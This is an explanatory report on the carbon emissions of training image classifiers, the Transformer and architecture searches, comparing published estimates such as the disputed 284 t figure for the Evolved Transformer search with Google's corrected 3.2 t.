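Google had an internal set of about 300 million pictures, known as JFT, with noisy labels assigned by software. In 2019 Alexander Kolesnikov and colleagues pre-trained a very wide 152-layer ResNet on it, called Big Transfer or BiT, and reached 87.5% accuracy. The run took 9,900 core-days on TPU v3 chips, which have two cores each, or 118,800 chip-hours. At Patterson and colleagues' measured average of 283 W per chip, it used about 33,600 kWh and emitted 12.5 t.

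Qizhe Xie and colleagues, also at Google, threw the JFT labels away. Their method, Noisy Student, works as follows:

1. Train a "teacher" network on ImageNet's labelled photographs.
2. Have the teacher label the 300 million JFT pictures, and keep the ones it is fairly sure about. After balancing the categories, this left 130 million, some of them duplicates.
3. Train a larger "student" on both sets, while distorting the pictures and randomly switching off parts of the network. The student has to match the teacher's answers under harder conditions, which is how it can become better than its teacher.
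4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

The final student reached 88.4%. Training one student of the largest size took six days on 2,048 TPU v3 cores, or about 147,000 chip-hours, which comes to 41,700 kWh and 15.5 t. The published procedure trained three students of that size in succession, and the last processed twice as many unlabelled pictures for each labelled one. On these assumptions, the three runs emitted at least 46 t in total. The students were EfficientNets, and this total excludes the energy for the automated architecture search that produced that family's basic design.

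These estimates are in line with those for the few very large runs in Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia's survey, which does not name the image classifiers involved.

### The Vision Transformer

In October 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google published the Vision Transformer, which dropped convolution almost entirely. It cuts a photograph into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and feeds the lists to a Transformer as if they were words in a sentence. The Transformer relates every part of its input to every other part using an operation called attention. It has to learn from examples that neighbouring pixels belong together, an assumption built into convolutional filters.

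This matters when there are few training examples. Trained on ImageNet-1K alone, the large Vision Transformers did worse than ResNets of similar size. They did about as well with the 14 million images of the full ImageNet, and better with JFT's 300 million. The largest model, ViT-H/14, reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above Noisy Student.

ViT-H/14 also took less compute to train. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported 2,500 core-days of pre-training, against 9,900 for BiT and 12,300 for Noisy Student, and presented the saving as one of their main results. On the same assumptions as before, training ViT-H/14 emitted about 3.2 t. The gap with Noisy Student is larger than these figures show, because the 12,300 core-days cover only one student model, trained for six days, and not the others in the chain.

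| Year | Model | Pre-training images | Accelerator-hours | Energy (kWh) | Emissions at 372 g/kWh (t) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | – | 240–288 | 59–70 | 0.022–0.026 | 59.3% |
| 2014 | VGG | – | 1,344–2,016 | 336–504 | 0.13–0.19 | 75.6% |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | – | 1,300–3,000 | 330–760 | 0.12–0.28 | 80.6% |
| 2018 | ResNeXt on Instagram | 3.5 billion | 177,000 | 53,000 | 20 | 85.4% (larger version) |
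| 2019 | BiT | 300 million | 119,000 | 33,600 | 12.5 | 87.5% |
| 2020 | Noisy Student (one student) | 300 million, filtered | 147,000 | 41,700 | 15.5 | 88.4% |
| 2020 | ViT-H/14 | 300 million | 30,000 | 8,500 | 3.2 | 88.55% |

The first three models trained only on ImageNet-1K. The table uses one carbon intensity for every run, so its figures are for comparison and are poor guides to what any particular run emitted. The accuracies are for single networks tested with different image sizes and amounts of averaging, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little.

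A smaller Vision Transformer, ViT-L/16, needed only 230 core-days of pre-training on the full ImageNet and reached 85.3% accuracy. Its training emitted about 0.3 t, in the same range as VGG and ResNet-152. Two years earlier, Facebook had needed hundreds of millions of Instagram pictures to reach that accuracy.

The Vision Transformer's design probably accounts for a good part of its four- to fivefold advantage over BiT and Noisy Student, but perhaps not all of it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warned that the training schedule, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) and other settings also affect how much compute pre-training needs. They therefore pre-trained ResNets and Vision Transformers on JFT in a controlled comparison, and found that the Transformers needed two to four times less compute to reach the same average accuracy across five datasets.

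Emissions from training image classifiers rose steeply between 2015 and 2018, before the Vision Transformer, when companies began to pre-train convolutional networks on enormous collections of pictures. This weakens the simple claim that Transformers drove up emissions. The Transformer then reduced the computation needed to reach a given accuracy, but only with a large pre-training set, which gave Google a reason to keep collecting pictures. In 2021 Xiaohua Zhai and colleagues at Google trained a Vision Transformer with about two billion parameters, three times as many as ViT-H/14, on some three billion pictures, and raised the ImageNet record to 90.45%.

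## The Transformer in machine translation, 2017

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a design for translating text. They trained it to translate English into German and French, and it outscored earlier systems. The larger of their two main versions trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs. Published estimates of its training emissions are 87 kg and 136 kg, while Google's previous translation system probably emitted close to 800 kg.

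### From recurrence to attention

Most of the leading translation systems before 2017 were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a list of numbers, called the state, after each word. Each state depends on the previous one, so a 30-word sentence takes 30 steps in a row however many chips are available. Researchers can keep a chip busier by processing many sentences at once, but fewer fit in its memory when they are long.

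The Transformer has no running state and relates words to each other through attention instead. From each word's numbers, the network first calculates three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. It then takes four steps:

1. It multiplies the word's query with the key of every word in the sentence, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives one score per word.
2. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, because very large scores make training stall.
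3. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax.
4. It averages the values of all the words using these weights, and the result becomes the word's new representation.

For a whole sentence, with one row per word in the matrices Q, K and V and keys of length d, this is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Training can teach the network to give "bank" a large weight when it processes "its" in "The bank raised its rates". Within a layer, the calculation for one word doesn't depend on the result for another, so a chip can process the whole sentence in one matrix multiplication. Each layer runs several attention calculations side by side (eight in the smaller version) and then passes every word through a small ordinary network. Since attention ignores word order, the researchers add a signal for each word's position. During training, the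 half of the network that writes the translation receives the correct translation with later words masked, so it can also work on all positions at once. The finished model still writes one word at a time.

Google's recurrent system already used attention to connect the part that processed English to the part that generated French. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and relied on attention throughout.

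### Google's recurrent system, 2016

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, describe GNMT, a network with eight recurrent layers for reading and eight for writing. They split each copy of the model across eight GPUs and trained 12 copies at once. Reading the sentence in both directions helps translation, but the split only worked because they limited this to the first layer. If every layer had read in both directions, each would have had to wait for the one below to finish the whole sentence, leaving enough parallel work for only two GPUs.

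Training on English–French took about six days on 96 Nvidia K80 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Tesla K80 GPU Accelerator* specification gives a maximum of 300 W for a board that carries two GPUs, or 150 W each. With the average carbon intensity from the survey of 95 models, the calculation runs:

96 GPUs × 144 hours = 13,824 GPU-hours

13,824 GPU-hours × 150 W = 2,074 kWh

2,074 kWh × 372 g per kWh = 771 kg CO2e

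That is four to six times the estimate for VGG two years earlier. It would double to about 1.5 t if Wu and colleagues were counting two-GPU boards, but they ran 12 copies of the model on eight GPUs each, which matches a count of 96 single GPUs.

They then refined the model for about three more days, training it directly to raise its BLEU score. On the same 96 GPUs, this would have added 386 kg. The refinement raised the English–French score from 38.95 to 39.92, but human raters saw no improvement. They gave combined sets of eight models an average of 4.46 out of 6 before the refinement and 4.44 after.

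### The training costs in the original paper

Vaswani and colleagues compared their two versions, base (65 million parameters) and big (213 million), with earlier systems on the same test sentences. These are the main single models in their comparison:

| System | Type | English–German BLEU | Training FLOP | English–French BLEU | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, refined | Recurrent | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
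| ConvS2S | Convolutional | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | Recurrent, using part of its parameters per input | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer (base) | Attention | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer (big) | Attention | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On English–German, the base model outscored every earlier system with about a third of the compute of the least compute-intensive one, but on English–French it had the lowest score in the table. The big model scored highest on English–French with about a sixth of GNMT's compute. On English–German, it used as much compute as GNMT and scored nearly four points higher. The paper's text gives the big model's English–French score as 41.0 instead of the table's 41.8, but 41.0 would still be the highest score for a single model.

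Vaswani and colleagues estimated the FLOP figures by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each GPU type, 2.8 trillion operations a second for a K80 and 9.5 trillion for the P100s they used. An NVIDIA datasheet lists 5.6 trillion for a two-GPU K80 board, so 2.8 trillion is the speed of one GPU. Multiplying that speed by 96 GPUs and six days gives the table's 1.4 × 10²⁰ for GNMT. This figure therefore leaves out the refinement, although GNMT's score includes it. Adding the three days of refinement would raise the figure to about 2.1 × 10²⁰ and widen the Transformer's advantage.

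Chip time is the more useful quantity for estimating energy. The big Transformer trained on 8 GPUs for 84 hours, or 672 GPU-hours. At 300 W per GPU and 372 g of emissions per kWh, that comes to 75 kg, about a tenth of GNMT's 771 kg. The assumed compute was a sixth of GNMT's, and the newer chips' greater speed per watt accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that the Transformer matched GNMT's English–French score about two-thirds of the way through its training run, using a ninth of GNMT's compute. The Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a recurrent system from 2014 to match that system's quality.

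The systems in these comparisons differed in training methods as well as architecture, so architecture may not explain the whole difference in results. Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, tried to separate the two effects by giving a recurrent network several techniques that had come with the Transformer, such as rescaling the numbers inside each layer to steady training and running several attention calculations in parallel. The improved network, RNMT+, scored 41.00 on English–French, against 40.73 for a big Transformer trained in the same software.

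The recurrent model RNMT+ did about 10% less arithmetic per sentence than the Transformer, but each GPU processed only 30 sentences a second, compared with 50 for the Transformer. Both took five days to train, RNMT+ on 32 P100s and the Transformer on 16. RNMT+ therefore needed about twice the GPU time for equal quality, a much smaller gap than the ninefold one between GNMT and the Transformer. Much of the rest of the GNMT gap probably came from training techniques that also worked for recurrent networks.

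### 87 kg or 136 kg

Two groups later estimated the emissions of the big Transformer's run, both assuming eight P100s for 84 hours in an average American data centre:

| | Power per GPU, with its share of the machine | PUE | Energy | Carbon intensity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* | 189 W | 1.58 | 201 kWh | 433 g/kWh | 87 kg |
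| Patterson and colleagues (2021) | 296 W | 1.59 | 316 kWh | 429 g/kWh | 136 kg |

Almost all of the difference comes from power. Strubell and colleagues didn't have the original machine, so they ran the model's public code for up to a day on a single Titan X, a different Nvidia GPU. They sampled the power of the GPU, processor and memory, then scaled the result to a machine with eight GPUs, which gave 1,515 W. Patterson and colleagues measured P100s and counted everything in the rack, including the fans, power supplies and network switch. They also suggest that different software and processors may explain part of the gap, and that Nvidia's power-reading tool may have sampled too rarely.

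The 136 kg figure is the better estimate for a P100 system because it covers more of the equipment and uses the right chip. Neither figure is likely to match the 2017 run's actual emissions, since Vaswani and most of his co-authors worked at Google, whose data centres had less overhead than the American average.

### The same training on different machines

Patterson and colleagues also calculated what the same model would emit elsewhere:

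| Set-up | Energy | Gross emissions | Net emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight P100s, average US data centre | 316 kWh | 136 kg | 136 kg |
| Eight P100s, Google's Iowa data centre | 221 kWh | 105.5 kg | 17.7 kg |
| Eight TPU v2 chips, Google's Iowa data centre | 40 kWh | 18.9 kg | 3.2 kg |

Moving the P100s to Iowa cuts energy use by 30% because the data center there wastes less energy. Gross emissions fall by only 22%, since Iowa's grid emitted more carbon per unit of electricity than the national average. Net emissions fall much further because Google bought wind power. Switching to TPUs cuts training time from 84 hours to 19 and also lowers power draw. In total, gross emissions fall sevenfold and net emissions 42-fold, with no change to the model.

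The P100s were slow partly because they ran at about 6.7 trillion operations a second, some 30% below the speed that Vaswani and colleagues had assumed, while the TPUs averaged 28.8 trillion. An architecture that suits parallel chips saves the most energy on chips that can exploit it, so any division of the savings between the better model and the better hardware is partly arbitrary.

### The 747-fold reduction

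In their 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues extended this comparison to 2021 and reported that emissions for the same quality had fallen 747-fold in four years. Their starting point was a Transformer trained on P100s in an average data centre in 2017. At their figures for PUE and carbon intensity, that run would have emitted about 155 kg, and a 747th of this is about 0.2 kg. The reduction has four factors:

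| Factor | 2017 | 2021 | Reduction by 2019 | Reduction by 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Transformer | Primer | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Machine | P100 | TPU v4 | 5.7 | 13.7 |
| Data centre | PUE 1.60 | PUE about 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Location | 488 g/kWh | about 54 g/kWh | about 6 | about 9 |
| **All four** | | | **65** | **747** |

The location reductions and the 54 g are calculated from the totals and are not published figures. The first three factors cut energy use 83-fold by 2021, so dividing the total 747-fold reduction by 83 gives a 9-fold reduction from location.

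The 2019 figure is for the Evolved Transformer, a variant that Google found by automated search. Primer came from a later search. In *Primer*, David So and colleagues (2021) measured a 4.2-fold saving over a version of Google's T5 language model in predicting the next word of English text. The 747-fold claim applies this saving to the 2017 Transformer, although nobody had shown that Primer saved as much in translation. In another comparison by So and colleagues, the saving was threefold. The saving also grew with the size of the run, so it might be smaller for a small translation model. Using 3 instead of 4.2 would reduce the 747-fold total to about 530.

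The machine factor of 13.7 combines the effects of newer manufacturing, circuits specialised for machine learning, and software that makes better use of those circuits. It is the largest of the four factors and the best supported, because the gain from P100 to TPU v2 is based on power measurements.

**Data centre.** This factor has little left to give, because a PUE can't go below 1.

Patterson and colleagues picked the American region where Google had the highest share of carbon-free energy, which in 2020 was Iowa. The state's grid emitted 478 g per kWh, barely less than the baseline's 488 g. The ninefold reduction from location therefore comes almost entirely from Google's clean-energy purchases, which the 2022 paper includes when calculating "gross" emissions. With the local grid's carbon intensity instead, the total reduction would be about 85-fold.

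The abstract of *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Level Out* (Liang, So and colleagues, 2022), the same work under another title, gives 650 instead of 747. Both figures apply to a company with the newest chips and a large supply of wind power. A university group still using P100s in an ordinary server room could have benefited from the better model, but not from the other three factors.

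### Why a cheaper design led to larger runs

These savings apply to reaching a fixed quality, but Vaswani and colleagues also trained a larger model to reach higher quality. Their base model, which already held the English–German record, trained in 12 hours and emitted about 12 kg by Strubell and colleagues' method. The larger model emitted seven times as much and scored 1.1 BLEU points higher on English–German and 3.7 higher on English–French.

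Later experiments suggest that the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small recurrent and Transformer language models and measured the compute each needed to reach the same error. The recurrent models needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a lenient target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extending the trend to the larger runs of 2017 gave a ratio of about 77.

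These ratios are far larger than the twofold gap in GPU time that Chen and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues compared a plain recurrent network, without Chen and colleagues' improvements, with a Transformer that included refinements from after 2017. The figure of 77 is also extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters. The trend matters more than the exact ratios, because if the advantage widens with compute, developers with the most chips gain the most from switching and have a reason to keep enlarging their runs.

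The architecture therefore lowered the emissions needed for a given translation quality and made larger training runs more worthwhile. Patterson and colleagues predict that total training emissions will fall by 2030 if the whole field adopts their practices, but that depends on developers not using the savings to train bigger models. In the survey of 95 models, emissions from training translation models kept rising until 2019, two years after the Transformer appeared. Public translation benchmarks left limited room for larger runs, since the English–French set has only 36 million sentence pairs and Chen and colleagues' Transformer stopped improving after about eight passes through it.

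## Architecture search and the disputed 284 tons

Google found the Evolved Transformer, a faster 2019 variant of the Transformer, by architecture search. In this method, a program proposes thousands of network designs, trains each one at least partly, scores them and uses the scores to propose better ones. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search had emitted 284 t of CO2e, which led to the comparison with the lifetime emissions of five cars. Two years later, Patterson and colleagues used Google's internal records to calculate 3.2 t. Their figure is right for the search itself, but it leaves out trial searches that probably emitted about eight times as much as the search.

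### Proposing, training and scoring designs

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, made the method a mainstream research topic. They searched for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories. Their program repeated four steps:

1. A small recurrent network, the controller, writes out a design as a list of choices. For each layer it picks the filter height, the filter width, the number of filters and the earlier layers that feed into it.
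2. The program builds that network and trains it for 50 epochs on 45,000 photographs.
3. It tests the network on 5,000 photographs kept out of training. The best accuracy from the last five epochs, cubed, becomes the score.
4. It adjusts the controller's parameters so that choices that led to high scores become more likely.

The search trained 12,800 designs, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. After some tuning and widening, the best one had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a similar hand-designed network. Another hand-designed network from the same family had already reached 3.46%.

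Zoph and Le did not say how long this took. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, gives three to four weeks. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. (Its footnote has "GPU-hours", an obvious mistake.) At 250 W per GPU and the 372 g per kWh used for earlier estimates, four weeks would have used 134 MWh and emitted 50 t, and three weeks would have emitted 37 t. On the same assumptions, Facebook's 2018 Instagram run emitted about 20 t.

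The 50 t figure is probably too high. It implies that each design took 42 GPU-hours to train, a rate of about 15 tiny photographs a second per GPU. An Nvidia M40 could train ResNet-50 on about 95 much larger photographs a second. Some of the GPUs may have sat idle, or the total may cover several searches, since Zoph and Le tried more than one set of options.

### How the cost fell

Zoph and colleagues reduced the computation needed by searching for small parts of a network instead of a whole one. Their controller designed two building blocks, called cells, on CIFAR-10, and the researchers stacked copies of them into a larger network for ImageNet. The search took 500 GPUs four days. The resulting network, NASNet, reached 82.7% top-1 accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published hand-designed network, and used 28% less arithmetic per image.

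The biggest reduction came from weight sharing. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, pointed out that earlier searches trained each network only to measure its accuracy, then threw its parameters away. In their method, every candidate is a path through one large network, and candidates that use the same operation in the same place share its parameters. The program alternates between training the shared parameters for one pass through the data and training the controller for about 2,000 steps with those parameters frozen. At the end it samples several designs, scores each on a single small batch, and trains only the best one from scratch. The search took under 16 hours on a single consumer graphics card. The network it found had an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, close to NASNet's 2.65%.

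*Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) brought the time down again, with an error of 2.82%. The table adds AmoebaNet, which Google found by an evolutionary search, using the hardware and time listed in *NSGA-Net* (2018):

| Search | Hardware | Time | GPU-days | Emissions at 372 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | 800 K40 GPUs | 3–4 weeks | 16,800–22,400 | 37–50 t |
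| NASNet, 2017 | 500 P100 GPUs | 4 days | 2,000 | 5.4 t |
| AmoebaNet, 2018 | 450 K40 GPUs | about 7 days | about 3,150 | 7 t |
| Pham and colleagues, 2018 | 1 GTX 1080 Ti | under 16 hours | under 0.7 | under 1.5 kg |
| *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours*, 2019 | 1 V100 | under 4 hours | under 0.2 | under 0.5 kg |

The emissions assume 300 W for the P100 and V100 and 250 W for the others, and leave out PUE.

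According to *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019), weight sharing stops any one design from reaching its best performance, and the procedure isn't guaranteed to settle on a good answer. The paper also cites studies in which designs found this way did about as well as designs picked at random from the same options. Zoph and colleagues had likewise found random search only slightly worse than their trained controller. Much of the credit for these results therefore belongs to the people who chose the options.

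### The Evolved Transformer search

In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le deliberately chose a search method that needed a lot of computation. The alternative, weight sharing, needed too much memory for models of the size they wanted, and a weight-sharing search was hard to start from an existing design. They started from the Transformer because searches that began with random designs produced models worse than the Transformer.

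Their program kept a population of 100 designs. It drew 30 at random, copied the best of them with a few random changes, trained the copy on English–German translation and scored it. Then it drew another 30 and replaced the worst of them with the new design.

To save computing time, the search first trained every design for 60,000 steps, where one step means processing one batch and adjusting the parameters once. As the search went on, only designs that beat the average score at one stage went on to the next. The second stage added 60,000 steps and the third added 120,000. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 designs stopped after the first stage. The search took 979 million steps, compared with 3.6 billion if every design had trained for the full 240,000.

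How much energy a step takes depends on the size of the model and the batch. The candidates were the size of the base Transformer, and each trained on one TPU v2 chip, which needed 10 hours for 300,000 steps. Patterson and colleagues measured the power at 208 W per chip, and Google's data centre in Georgia had a PUE of 1.10 and a grid intensity of 431 g per kWh:

979 million steps ÷ 300,000 × 10 hours = 32,633 TPU-hours

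32,633 TPU-hours × 208 W × 1.10 = 7,466 kWh

7,466 kWh × 431 g per kWh = 3.2 t CO2e

Strubell and colleagues assumed instead that each step was a step of the big Transformer on eight P100 GPUs, which needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps:

979 million steps ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours = 274,120 hours on eight GPUs

274,120 hours × 1,515 W × 1.58 = 656,347 kWh

656,347 kWh × 433 g per kWh = 284 t CO2e

### The 88-fold gap

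Patterson and colleagues get from one result to the other in two stages:

| Assumption | Chip-hours | Power per chip | PUE | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Transformer on eight P100s, average US data centre | 2,193,000 | 189 W | 1.58 | 284 t |
| Base Transformer on one P100, average US data centre | 117,480 | 189 W | 1.58 | 15.2 t |
| Base Transformer on one TPU v2, Google's Georgia data centre | 32,633 | 208 W | 1.10 | 3.2 t |

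The first correction lowers the estimate 18.7-fold. A step of the big model takes 2.3 times as much GPU time as a step of the base model, and the search used batches of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 32,768, which is an eighth of the work. The second correction lowers the estimate almost fivefold. The TPUs did 3.3 times as much of this work per watt-hour as the P100s, and the lower PUE reduced emissions by another factor of 1.4. The grid made no difference, since Georgia's electricity was about as carbon-intensive as the American average.

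Patterson and colleagues describe the smaller set-up as a "proxy task", a stand-in that takes less computation than the real task. That description makes the misreading look more careless than it was. David So and colleagues wrote that they had looked for a proxy, found none good enough, and searched directly on the full translation task. They reduced the model and batch sizes, and gave those details in separate parts of the paper. Patterson and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the search, agree that the information was scattered.

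Patterson and colleagues also had an interest in a low figure, as most of them worked at Google. But anyone can check the larger correction from published numbers. Strubell and colleagues' table has another row for the search, which lists 32,623 hours on one TPU, almost exactly the figure that Patterson and colleagues later used. That row gives no emissions because the chip's power draw was not public. Together, the TPU and P100 rows imply that one TPU v2 did the work of 67 P100s, while Patterson and colleagues measured a TPU v2 as four to five times as fast as a P100. The widely quoted cost of at least $150,000 also came from the TPU row, so that estimate used roughly the right number of hours.

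In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2020) halved the emissions estimate to 142 t by assuming that cloud companies ran on 50% renewable power. They kept the figure of 274,120 hours.

An organisation without Google's chips would have emitted more than 3.2 t. The 15.2 t in the table uses Strubell and colleagues' power estimate. Using the 271 W average that Patterson and colleagues measured for P100 systems raises it to about 22 t.

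Neither group counted the trials that So and colleagues ran to test their method before the main search. These trials covered six versions of the method, each run three times. The runs without hurdles used about 446 million steps each, and those with the full method averaged 422 million. If the runs that began from random designs used about as many, the 18 trials would have taken nearly 8 billion steps, eight times as many as the main search. At the same energy per step, they would have used about 60 MWh of electricity and produced 26 t of emissions. The whole project would then have emitted roughly 29 t, a tenth of the disputed figure and nine times the corrected one.

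### From a one-time search to "training one model"

The summary table in Strubell and colleagues' paper listed the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", with emissions of 626,155 lb (284 t). A few rows above, it listed 126,000 lb for a car over its lifetime, including fuel. Someone who read only the table could easily conclude that training one language model emits as much as five cars do over their lifetimes.

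Patterson and colleagues say the popular press made this mistake. In their 2022 paper, they also found it in academic work, including two papers that put training the Evolved Transformer at more than two million GPU-hours, millions of dollars and the emissions of five cars. The magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a projection that training one future model would emit as much as New York City does in a month, which they trace to the same 2019 study.

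"Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training" estimates that training a medium-sized Evolved Transformer takes 120 TPU-hours, costs $40 and emits 2.4 kg of CO2e, about 120,000 times less than the 284 t. That ratio is the product of two factors: the 284 t estimate was 88 times too high for the search, and the search emitted about 1,350 times as much as one training run. The ratio is somewhat inflated because the 2.4 kg is net of Google's wind power in Iowa, while the 284 t is a gross figure. The run's gross emissions were 14.3 kg, which gives a ratio of about 20,000.

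### Does a search pay for itself?

Patterson and colleagues argue that the search happens only once, so its emissions should be weighed against the savings from reusing the design. Their main example is Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. They calculate that using the Evolved Transformer cut Meena's training emissions by 48.5 t, 15 times what the search emitted.

The calculation assumes that Google would otherwise have trained an equally good Meena with the ordinary Transformer, using about 50% more energy than the actual 232 MWh. The paper's own measurements on translation suggest a smaller saving, because the ordinary Transformer needed only about a third more energy on TPUs and a fifth more on P100s. At those rates, the saving would be about 31 t or 19 t. Either amount is several times the emissions of the main search. If the trials are included, 31 t is just about enough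 to offset the project's emissions, but 19 t is not.

No one had tested the saving at Meena's size either. So and colleagues' largest translation models had about 220 million parameters, a twelfth as many as Meena, and in their main comparison the Evolved Transformer's lead shrank from 0.7 BLEU points for the smallest models to 0.2 for the largest. They thought this might be due to overfitting (memorising the training data), which would matter less with a much larger dataset. The Evolved Transformer also outperformed the Transformer at predicting the next word in English text, the task Google trained Meena on, but again they compared the two only at a modest size.

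For small models, it takes far more training runs to recover the energy used by the search. Training the translation model on TPUs took 40 kWh with the ordinary Transformer and 30 kWh with the Evolved one, so recovering the search's 7,500 kWh would take 750 runs. In 2022 Patterson and colleagues wrote that a search is a net gain if people train the resulting model "more than a few times". That is true of models like Meena, but not of translation models like those in the search. They also point out that people have copied the code for EfficientNet, another family of designs found by a search, more than 4,000 times on GitHub. Copying the code doesn't necessarily mean training the model, but reuse on that scale makes the argument plausible for popular designs.

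The case that architecture search saves energy overall is stronger for later searches. The search that produced *Primer* looked for the design that took the least training time to reach a given quality, so a change that doubled the time per step but tripled what the model learned from each example counted as an improvement. That search used 6.2 MWh. If Primer needs a third of the energy of an ordinary Transformer, the lower of its reported savings, using it for one run that would have taken 10 MWh saves about 6.7 MWh, more than the search used. Transformer searches have also become cheaper. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) reports a search that cost about $1,250 on eight V100s and found a design that did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four tests.

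Architecture search is therefore a poor explanation for the growth in emissions from the largest runs. Zoph and Le's search may have been among the most carbon-intensive machine-learning projects of its time, but even the high estimate of 50 t is less than a tenth of what GPT-3 emitted in 2020. By then, a search could be run with almost no emissions.

### The emissions of ordinary tuning

Most researchers never run an architecture search, but nearly all train a model many times with different settings, such as the size of each parameter adjustment. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs of one of their own projects, a 2018 model that labels the grammatical structure of sentences and whose paper won a best-paper award. Over 172 days, the team ran 123 rounds of tuning, with 4,789 training jobs. The shortest job crashed after three minutes, and the longest ran for nine days. Together the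 jobs took 239,942 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 58 GPUs running continuously for the 172 days.

One run of the finished model took 120 GPU-hours and emitted 39 lb (18 kg). The whole project emitted 78,468 lb (35.6 t), about 2,000 times as much. That is 11 times the 3.2 t of the Evolved Transformer search, and more than the search and its trials together. The comparison is not quite even, because the tuning ran on older GPUs and the estimate used average American figures for PUE and electricity. But the estimate was based on a record of every job, which the 284 t estimate lacked. Strubell and colleagues estimated that adapting the model to a new dataset would take 24 jobs and emit about 425 kg.

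### How much do final-run figures leave out?

For this small model, the final run was 0.05% of the total. Patterson and colleagues note that repeating a month-long run many times is impractical, so developers of large models probably experiment on smaller tasks first. They cite one project in which exploration took about as much computing as the final training.

Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, give a fuller account of an Arabic language-model project. The electricity breaks down as follows:

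| Part of the project | Electricity (MWh) |
|---|---|
| Training the largest model (13 billion parameters) | 22.9 |
| Training three smaller models | 18.7 |
| Research and development runs | 10.7 |
| Storing and moving data | 3.5 |
| Processing text | 2.35 |
| Researchers' laptops and screens | about 1 |
| **Total** | **about 59** |

About 30% of the electricity went to work other than training the four main models. A paper that reported only the largest model's run would have counted just 39% of the total. The final run's share of BLOOM's computing emissions was similar, at 37%. Lakim and colleagues assumed their chips ran at full rated power, which makes the totals rough but affects the shares less. They also left out hardware manufacturing.

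On this evidence, final-run figures leave out most of a project's emissions. The whole project emitted about two and a half times as much as the largest run for BLOOM and Noor, and 2,000 times as much for the small model that Strubell and colleagues studied. These few accounts are not enough to show what is typical, and Patterson and colleagues note that papers rarely, if ever, report all the resources used to develop a model.

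Company totals support the same conclusion, though less directly. Machine learning, including research and testing, took 10% to 15% of Google's energy in sample weeks of 2019, 2020 and 2021. At the lower share, that would be about 1.5 TWh in 2020. More than half went to inference, but even if only a fifth went to training, the four large Google language models that Patterson and colleagues examined, which used 521 MWh in total, would account for less than 0.2% of one year's training energy. Much of the rest was routine training for Google's products, so this is weak evidence about the development of any one model.

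If small models generally need many more trials for each final run than large ones do, the emissions of whole projects would have grown less since 2012 than those of final runs. Suppose the AlexNet project emitted 100 times as much as its final run, and the GPT-3 project three times as much as its own. The rise in emissions between the two projects would then be about 33 times smaller than the rise between their final runs. These multiples are invented, because neither team published a full account, but with a gap of that kind, the hundred-thousandfold rise in the AI Index would reflect the growth of single runs and considerably overstate the growth in whole projects' emissions.

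## Language models trained on unlabelled text, 2018 to 2020

Facebook's researchers could train on billions of Instagram pictures because users had already tagged them. Text doesn't need tags, since a program can hide a word and train the model to predict it. From 2018, language researchers used this method to train models on far more text than anyone could have annotated. Meena, which Google trained in December 2019, used a measured 232 MWh of electricity, about 840 times the estimated 275 kWh for ELMo, published in February 2018.

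### How text supplies its own answers

A translation model learns from pairs of sentences that people have written, while a language model needs only one sentence, such as "The bank raised its rates". Given the first four words, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. If "rates" gets a probability of 0.1, the error is −ln 0.1, or 2.3; at 0.5, it would be 0.69. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make "rates" more likely. Researchers often report the average error as perplexity, which is e raised to that average. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely words.

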